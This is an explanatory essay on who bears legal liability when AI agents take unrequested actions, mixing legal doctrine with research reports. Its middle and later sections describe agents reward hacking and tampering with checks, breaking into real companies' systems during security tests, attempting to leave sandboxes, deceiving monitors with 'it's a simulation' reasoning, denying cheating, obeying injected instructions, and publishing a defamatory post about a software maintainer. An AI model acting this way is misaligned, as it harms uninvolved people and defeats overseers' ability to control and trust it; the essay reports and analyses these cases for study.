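# Who answers for harm when an AI agent acts without being asked

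## What counts as an unrequested action, and who might answer for it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking steps itself, such as sending email, running code or filling in forms. The model, usually a large language model like those used in chatbots, breaks the goal into smaller tasks and uses each result to choose the next step. The agent carries out these steps using conventional software that engineers call tools, which can search the web or change a database, for example. A chatbot drafts an email for a person to send, but an agent can send it itself. In *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), more than 20 members of the country's legal community considered who should bear the loss when an agent causes harm.

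People use agents largely because they do not have to spell out the steps. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and liability, lists "goal underspecification" among the marks of an agent, meaning the ability to work from a broad goal without detailed instructions. An agent therefore takes many steps that no person specifically told it to take. These are unrequested actions, and most of them are harmless, such as running a search nobody asked for or opening a file on the way to an answer. An action is not a fault just because nobody requested it. But the easiest way to find out who answers for an action is to look for the person who ordered it, and nobody ordered these.

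### The people around an agent

There are usually several companies between the model and the person an agent harms. IMDA's working group sorted them by what each controls, and the table below summarizes its list.

| Party | Part in the agent | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model | Training data, safety tests, built-in limits | How others adapt and instruct the model |
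| Tool provider | Supplies the functions the agent calls, such as a browser | How the tool works and who has access | When the agent calls the tool |
| Platform provider | Runs a service on which others build agents | Terms of use, choice of models on offer | The agent a customer builds |
| Maker of the agent software | Joins model and tools into a working agent | Standing instructions, order of tasks, approval steps | How the buyer uses it, and the buyer's data |
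| Deployer | Sets the agent running for its own purposes | Permissions, choice of task, supervision | Flaws in the design |
| User | Works with the agent day to day | Requests, monitoring, approvals | Flaws in the design |
| Third party | Suffers the effects | Almost nothing | Every decision above |

"Developer" covers both the company that trains the model and the company that builds the agent software, which are often the same. The deployer and the user can also be the same person, since someone who runs an agent at home gives it both its permissions and its daily requests. IMDA's group briefly considered calling such a person a deployer but decided to keep her as a user. This matches the European Union's AI Act, under which personal, non-professional use does not make anyone a deployer.

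The model developer shapes how the agent behaves in general but has little idea where it will be used. The deployer knows exactly what the agent is for, but can do little about its basic behaviour beyond limiting what it can access.

### An invented case

In an invented case, a small firm tells its agent to reduce unpaid invoices. The agent uses a cancelled price list to calculate debts that do not exist, then emails 400 customers notices of default, which formally state that a customer has failed to pay. The firm's staff spend $30,000 worth of working time fixing the problem, and one customer loses a $200,000 contract because of the notice. The firm had neither asked the agent to send notices of default nor told it not to.

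The firm is the deployer. The maker of the agent software and the company that trained the model are developers. The customers are third parties because they neither built the agent nor set it running, though they do have contracts with the firm as its buyers. Nobody is injured and nothing physical is damaged. The firm, which chose to use an agent, bears the $30,000 loss, while the $200,000 loss falls on a business that had no say in that choice.

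### How far an action stands from an instruction

If the firm had written the notice itself and told the agent to send it to those 400 addresses, the agent would have been acting on an order. Such cases pose little legal difficulty. According to IMDA, existing doctrines can "look through" the agent to whoever gave the instruction.

An instruction that specifies only a result leaves the agent to choose the means. The firm asked for fewer unpaid invoices, which the agent could have achieved by sending polite reminders or, on a literal reading, by cancelling the invoices.

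Sometimes no one gives the agent a goal, and it sets its own. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) describes a hypothetical household agent that overhears its owner complaining about a coworker, logs on to Twitter and posts damaging lies about the coworker. The owner had given the agent access to the account but had not asked it to do anything. The coworker might sue the owner for authorising the agent to post, and the owner might blame the manufacturer for a dangerous design. HAI's researchers expected that experts on both sides would have theories and that the truth would remain unclear.

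An outdated objective is a goal or instruction that the agent still follows after someone has withdrawn it, the work is complete, or circumstances have made it obsolete. The cancelled price list is an example, since it was once a valid instruction about what to charge. This kind of action therefore has a human author, who can reply that the instruction no longer applied. Who answers for the harm then largely depends on whether anyone told the agent about the change or removed the old list.

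An agent departs furthest from what it was asked to do when it acts against an instruction. IMDA's group considered a hypothetical in which a user, Alice, tells her agent to ask before it takes any high-impact action. She then sends it to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud company that stores it is down for maintenance and Alice is asleep. The agent hacks into the company's servers, which prolongs the outage and exposes other people's files, and some of those people become victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent classes the hack as high-impact and notes that it would normally consult Alice, but it goes ahead because the class might fill up.

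These grades can overlap. Alice's agent broke a standing instruction while choosing a means to a goal she had set, and the invoice agent chose a means while relying on outdated information. The line between a means and a new goal also depends on how the original goal is described. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a threat of default is part of "reducing unpaid invoices" or a campaign against customers that nobody wanted.

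The distance matters most for legal rules that depend on what somebody intended or knew. IMDA's group thought it would be hard to find any human intention behind a specific act when an agent departs from its instructions or carries them out unexpectedly. The group also saw a risk that whoever controls the agent could disclaim liability precisely because it behaved unexpectedly. The distance matters less for rules about carelessness, because a firm can be careless about an email it never ordered, for instance by giving an agent its whole customer list and no limits.

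### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

To "answer for" a harm can mean several things. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened, put it right and accept the consequences. Moral responsibility concerns whether it is fair to blame someone. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Writers often conflate responsibility and liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, and focusing only on who must pay then neglects the other two meanings. Those matter more to most of the 400 customers, who have lost little money and want a retraction and some assurance that it will not happen again.

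Hong Kong's banking supervisor has told banks that their boards and senior managers remain accountable for every decision an AI system makes on the bank's behalf. According to an article on AI agents in Solicitors Journal, this may inform a court's view of who owes compensation, but it does not settle the question.

Liability comes in several forms. If the victim has a contract with the wrongdoer, the contract may determine liability, but it ordinarily protects only the people who made it. Other victims rely mainly on tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

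Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused a loss of a kind that a reasonable person would have expected. Lawyers call that last requirement foreseeability. These elements are broadly the same across common-law countries, where judges develop much of the law case by case.

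Strict liability is liability for harm even where the defendant took reasonable care, so the victim does not have to prove fault. It usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed, as when an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs at work. If a clerk at the invoice firm had carelessly sent the 400 notices, a customer would rely on this rule. It does not apply easily to software. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal practitioners and academics, published a non-binding statement on the private law of England and Wales. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce reasoned that one can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable, and that an AI tool is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who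 misuses the tool.

Under product liability, a maker is liable for harm caused by a defective product, generally without proof of carelessness. Countries differ on whether this covers software. According to IMDA, Singapore's rules do not cover losses from AI. An EU directive that member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026 expressly treats software and AI systems as products.

### Why nobody can sue the agent

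A court can order payment only from a legal person, meaning a human being, a company or another body the law recognises. Only legal persons can owe duties, own property or be defendants. An AI agent is not a legal person. It has no bank account of its own, so even if a court could give judgment against it, there would be no money to collect.

The word "agent" causes some confusion here because it already had a legal meaning. In law, an agent is a person whom someone else, the principal, authorises to deal with others on the principal's behalf. Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), examined British, Australian and American law and concluded that "AI agent" is a technological label with no such legal meaning, since the software cannot give legal assent or bear responsibility. Jason Allen and Florian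 Gamper, in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), object to the opposite view, that AI systems are "mere tools", but they too hold that liability must in the end attach to a human being or a legal entity.

Some American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho was the first, in 2022. Its law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). North Dakota followed in 2023. Utah HB 249, from 2024, forbids any governmental entity in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Tennessee's governor signed a similar measure in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026), although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the bill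 as pending in June. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

Critics call these laws premature, especially when they also declare that AI cannot be conscious, but the motive is often more practical. An Oklahoma legislator told the Kiowa County Press (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*) that if AI lacks personhood, "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI".

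That worry has an economic basis. Companies are legal persons without being human, so the status could be extended further, and in 2021 the HAI researchers were not ready to rule out treating a sufficiently individual agent somewhat like a corporation, perhaps with compulsory insurance. But a company normally has assets. Claudio Zucca points out in his abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so owners could split their business among many of them, each with hardly any money to meet a claim. The customer who lost the $200,000 contract could then sue the AI entity but would collect little or nothing. Proposals to give agents their own legal duties have to solve this problem.

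### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

If the agent cannot answer for harm it causes, some person or company must, unless it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for what a learning machine does.

Matthias argues that we can fairly blame people only for what they control, which means they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual, which explains what the machine will do. For example, someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that. This division doesn't work for a machine that learns in use. Its behaviour depends partly on what it has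 encountered since it left the factory, so the manufacturer can no longer predict it, and the operator never could.

Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The software is working as designed, because it learns by trial and error and will sometimes make mistakes. Nobody has enough control over this particular error to deserve blame for it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

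Today's agents only partly fit Matthias's description, since they may not learn in use. They can still be unpredictable, because the same model can act differently with each new request, tool or document. His argument depends on unpredictability, so it still applies. It is weaker where it moves from blame to law. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but strict liability does not depend on blame, so a legislature could accept everything he wrote about fairness and still make the manufacturer pay.

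Matthias also conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He set this aside as a different point, adding that there might have been no safe alternative to sell. His critics can argue from it that although nobody chose to strand the executive, people did choose to build the system, install it and let it run without supervision. Likewise, someone at the invoice firm decided that an agent could write to customers without a person reading the emails first. Several members of IMDA's group reasoned that because everyone in the trade knows agents do unexpected things, those who build and use them might be taken to have foreseen and accepted the risk.

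The strength of that reply depends on the kind of harm. The group doubted that negligence law could treat a harm as foreseeable just because someone could expect something to go wrong. Wrong bills are an easy case, since anyone who lets software chase debts can expect mistakes about who owes what. A break-in at a cloud company by an assistant sent to book a class is a much harder case, and the group thought it at least arguable that the loss was too far removed from anything Alice or the agent's maker should have expected.

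Even when people clearly made the relevant choices, responsibility may be spread among too many of them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. One cause she named was "many hands", the difficulty of assigning moral responsibility to any one person when several contribute to an outcome. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies her warning to machine learning. Matthias describes harm that nobody controlled, whereas with many hands several parties each controlled a part. In the invoice case, the model developer may have trained a model that rarely checks whether old documents are still correct, the agent's maker may have left out an approval step, and the firm may have left the old list in a shared folder. Each could then truthfully say that the others could have prevented the harm.

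IMDA's group distinguished two difficulties in such cases. The first is that the facts may be too costly to establish or protected as trade secrets. The second is that people could disagree about how to divide the blame even if they knew every fact. Establishing the facts is harder when agents hand work to other agents. In Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a single task spread over thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what made any of the decisions.

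Writers who agree that people remain responsible can still disagree about how to divide the blame. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whoever accepts a service could have refused it, so the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user has final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain. Interface argues that the more an agent does without supervision, the less its user controls, so responsibility should move towards the developers, much as British law moves it from the person in a self-driving car to the companies behind the car.

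Burgess's view suits a business that knew what it was buying and could have bought something else. It is less convincing for a consumer who clicked through terms that disclaimed every unexpected action. The invoice firm falls between the two. It probably could not have changed the agent's design or negotiated the contract, but it picked the task and could have asked to see the first few notices before the rest went out.

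## How agents come to act unasked, and how often they do

The model inside an agent chooses each step based on text that contains the goal, any standing instructions and a record of the steps so far. This process doesn't require a person to have asked for the step. The invoice agent produced its notices of default by the same process it would have used for polite reminders.

### Open goals and obstacles

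Training partly explains such choices. Developers improve agents through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to get a high score without doing the job the score was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The habit of taking shortcuts can carry over into work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models long tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that checks the result. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that in 72% of cheating episodes, the model wrote out an explicit rationale, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving.

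A shortcut does harm when it removes something other people depend on. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of how AI models behave. An agent was asked to free up space in a file store that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. This met the literal request, which was only to free up space.

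Obstacles can lead agents to take actions nobody asked for. A conventional program that cannot find a file usually stops with an error message. An agent responds to the error and keeps working, which is partly why people value agents. But some obstacles are intentional, and some tasks are impossible. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports a case from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which a faulty set-up had made a security task impossible to complete. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute. This set off an alarm but did no damage.

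### Four break-ins by test agents

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its agents had broken into other organisations' computers. All four happened during security exercises in which the agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice machine. The agent was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Its instructions did not list which systems it could attack. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in such exercises.

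Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had already described three of the incidents. For that report, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of its models' runs. After finding a fourth incident, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

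An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In four runs, agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with almost the same name. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent downloaded users' records and deleted an account. An unreleased research model lost contact with its practice machine, searched for it and broke into a nearby system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

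In July the company blamed the incidents mainly on faulty set-ups, because the models kept describing their surroundings as a simulation. In September it decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs, and it named two faults in the models themselves. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

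The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed each result the agent had received during its run, on its own, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the agent had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but rarely did so while following a plan that depended on the internet being fake.

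Recognising that the internet might be real did not stop the agent either. The researchers replayed the run from just before the agent committed to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The agent now mentioned this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

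Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission because it could reach the company's site from the exercise. Adding proof that the company was real only reduced the share of replays in which it acted against the site from 69% to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and most of those cases involved only reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Deployers of an agent like this would do better to state what is off limits than to rely on it noticing that real people are involved.

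Anthropic then built simulations of similar situations and ran eight of its models through them. In the security exercises, the agent could solve the problem only by going outside the permitted systems. In the coding tasks, it could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, a closed environment that keeps its actions away from real systems.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in a security exercise (% of runs) | Attempt to leave the sandbox in a coding task (% of runs) |
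|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the program running the simulations tried to provoke misconduct. The newer models had more mixed results in replays of the original incidents. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost always went ahead at the point where the research model had turned against neighbouring systems.

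Still, the zero for Mythos 5.1 suggests that developers can train an agent to stop. One method is to give a model impossible tasks and reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind. It trained another version without them and penalized that version for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, its alignment scores were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. Customers who dislike interruptions put the same pressure on every developer.

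Agents were also persistent in an incident at AISI in July 2026, where the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed.

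A model's remark that its surroundings are simulated is weak evidence that it would behave well if it thought they were real. In the company's own simulated security exercises, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly describing their surroundings as simulated. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

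### Instructions without authority, and broad permissions

Opus 4.7 assumed a permission that nobody had given. Agents can also follow instructions from people who have no right to give them. A model reads its deployer's instructions alongside emails, web pages and files, and it cannot always tell an order from a passage that merely looks like one. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in material that an agent will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. For example, a customer of the invoice firm could end an email with an instruction to mark every invoice as paid. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model.

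An agent can start cheating because it sees other agents cheat, even if none of them tells it to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A deployer who tests one agent alone may therefore learn little about how it will behave in a team.

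AI agents do not always copy other agents' bad behavior. Anthropic built a simulation loosely based on the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's test agents into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Agents in the simulation could find notes in which other agents explained how to carry out the attack. None of the eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

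An agent's permissions let it act on a misjudgement. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been closed off from the internet as intended. The invoice agent could reach 400 customers because the firm had given it both the mailing list and the ability to send messages.

A deployer can also have each action checked before it runs. Anthropic tested one such check, which blocks actions it classes as dangerous, on the transcripts of three incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise. A separate monitor that also read the agents' reasoning flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about half when researchers removed the reasoning. Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too.

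### Outdated objectives

An agent may correctly carry out an objective that is out of date. Older software can do this too, as when a timer keeps sending a weekly report to a manager who has left. But older software tends to fail when its surroundings change, and the failure alerts somebody. An agent may work around the change, so nobody gets that warning.

The research model's break-in is a well-documented example. The exercise automatically shut down the practice machine after 24 hours, while the agent was still working on it. Nobody told the agent, though it soon discovered that the machine was gone. Its goal of getting data from that machine no longer made sense, but it searched for the machine anyway, reached the public internet, scanned the neighbouring addresses and broke into one of the systems it found there.

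Anthropic's researchers later replayed this run, but told the agent that if a fault made the task impossible, it could use a command to end the task without penalty, as long as it gave a valid reason. In every replay that started from the shutdown, the agent gave up within four turns. The early Opus 4.6 agent already had a command for quitting and tried it after accidentally making its target unreachable, but another misconfiguration kept the command from working. The agent tried seven more times, but it also kept looking for the data and ended up in the stranger's machine. In both cases the agent noticed that its task had become impossible but lacked a working way to stop, which whoever builds or runs the agent should provide.

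An instruction can stay in an agent's stored memory long after everyone has forgotten giving it. A language model does not carry memory from one session to the next, so agent software often saves notes and adds them to the text of later sessions. If the invoice agent saved a note in March to use the spring price list, the software could add it to a session in June with nothing to show that it was old. Replacing the list in the shared folder would not change the note. The research model also kept notes for itself this way. Nobody questioned its reasoning during the real run, but when a researcher did so in one replay, it answered that its theory of a simulated internet was unsupported and that it would rewrite that part of its notes.

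An agent running a scheduled task may have no sign that anything has changed since someone wrote the instruction. A timer might start a new session every Monday with that same instruction, and the session includes no history unless the software supplies it. If the person who wrote the instruction has left the firm, perhaps nobody else knows the task exists. To stop, the agent would have to reject an instruction that looks valid. This danger follows from how the software works, but there is little public evidence of how often it leads to harm.

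A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during long runs agent software periodically replaces the older part of the record with a summary. If the summary omits a limit or a cancellation, the agent may carry on as though nobody had given it. Mythos 5's run went through two of these replacements. Researchers paused the transcript at many points to ask whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged that they might fell to almost nothing after the first replacement and rose to about 40% after the second, although the agent was on the same real internet throughout.

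An instruction can also become less effective while it is still in the agent's context. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 during a run that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the next step, the agent stopped 90% of the time. With one turn of its own work in between, it stopped 55% of the time, and with three turns, 40%. The researchers found the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied in depth. If cancellations work like this reminder, a deployer who sends one to a busy agent cannot assume it will still have an effect a few steps later.

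Agents left running after their deployer has moved on combine these problems. The test agents worked for between 10 and 34 hours in each run, with no person stepping in between actions. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. The Opus 4.6 agent stopped when it used up its text allowance. The research model did stop on its own after recognising a real company's name, but when researchers replayed that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Time and usage limits were more dependable than the agents' judgement, but an abandoned agent with valid passwords and a paid account may have neither kind of limit.

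There is little direct evidence on whether agents notice that an instruction has lapsed. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a task, then withdrawing it, completing it by other means or letting its deadline pass, and counting how often the agent continued. The replays with a quitting command come close, but in those the target had visibly disappeared. The reminder experiment concerned a limit that still applied. Neither tested a case like a price list that looks normal but is out of date, which is probably a more common problem in an office.

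### What the published rates measure

In December 2026 Gray Swan published rates at which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

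| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the test is useful for comparing them. A gap as wide as 0.8% to 62.8% gives a deployer good reason to prefer one model over another, and makes it hard to argue that cheating at the higher rates is unavoidable in agents.

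The rates are much less useful for predicting what will happen in a particular firm, because each is an average over 25 scenarios. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, and a firm whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating than the average rate. The test also counts only cheating, so it leaves out many other unrequested actions, such as applying a cancelled price list in good faith.

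Measured rates of cheating vary greatly with the test and with how researchers count. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of security tasks and found that 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Explicit rules and warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after a warning.

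According to 茄子, five models tried to cheat in AISI's security tests of July 2026, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, so a deployer cannot find out how often its agent cheats just by asking it.

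A newer model can behave worse than an older one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest rate in the table above, but the tests are too different to show how much of that lower rate is due to improvement in the model.

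There are collections of cases from ordinary use, but no reliable rates. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 24 came from public documents, and the compilers believe most of those occurred during real use. In 25 of the 44, the agent both overstepped its task and was deceptive in some way. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the compilers chose cases that were interesting or well described, and they cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld far more severe ones.

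A larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 user reports posted online. An AI classifier sorted them, and nobody has verified the events. The most common label is "overeagerness", with 1,566 reports. Another 622 involve destructive actions, and 73 involve unauthorised communication, the category closest to the invoice case. The classifier rated about 79% of all reports as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. None of the published categories covers outdated instructions, so any such cases are counted under other labels.

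Neither collection records how many tasks agents completed without trouble. People seldom post about an agent that did its job, and many never discover what an agent did wrong. Anthropic's search found seven harmful runs among 481 million transcripts, but this doesn't give a rate for office work, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and the search looked only for a particular kind of severe incident. The company thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the agent to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for break-ins but less reassuring about milder overstepping, since its models also tried to leave their sandboxes in coding tasks unrelated to security.

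## False information published or filed by agents

Agents write many false statements, most of which stay in the records of their work. The harm starts when an agent publishes a false statement about a real person or files one with an authority that may act on it. Agents did both in 2026, and the two incidents are documented well enough to examine how the law would apply to them.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

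Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. He reviews pull requests, which are changes to the code that anyone can propose through the website GitHub. In February 2026 he closed a pull request from an account called crabby-rathbun. The account belonged to an AI agent that also used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run agents on their own computers.

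In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gave two reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, because reviewing code takes volunteers' time. He had also written up this task, a small speed improvement, so that a beginner could learn from it, and had spent longer on the write-up than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

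The agent researched Shambaugh and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice and included some invented details. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the post to 11 February. The next day, Willison (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had linked to the post under the closed request, adding "Judge the code, not the coder". The agent later published an apology but left the original post online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to the agent's blog.

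The deployer came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the deployer said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, run a website and blog often about its work. When the agent reported comments on its code, the deployer usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. The statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but the surrounding denials suggest that a "not" is missing. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the deployer's only guidance was "you should act more professional".

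The agent's character came from a file called SOUL.md, which was part of its memory between sessions. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. Apart from a rule against being "an asshole" and leaking private information, everything was "fair game". The file contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file itself, and the deployer did not know when the line about not standing down was added.

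Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the deployer ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was only posing as an agent. His evidence includes a record of 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack eight hours in. That makes a human author unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a message from the deployer along the way, and nobody has published the agent's full action log. Shambaugh thinks it matters little to the public whether the agent acted without direction, because personal attacks become easy to produce either way. It could decide a court case, though, since a deployer who ordered the attack would have known what the agent was going to do.

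The technology news site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair containing fabricated quotations attributed to Shambaugh. In one, he supposedly warned that agents can research people and publish stories about them at scale. His blog blocks AI tools from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up plausible quotations when it could not open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had generated the quotations and retracted the article, and the reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to blame this time, because the falsehoods came from a journalist who had used an AI tool and failed to check its output, not from an agent acting unasked.

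### An invented witness statement in Philadelphia

In the Philadelphia case the developer was also the deployer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Hutchinson's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

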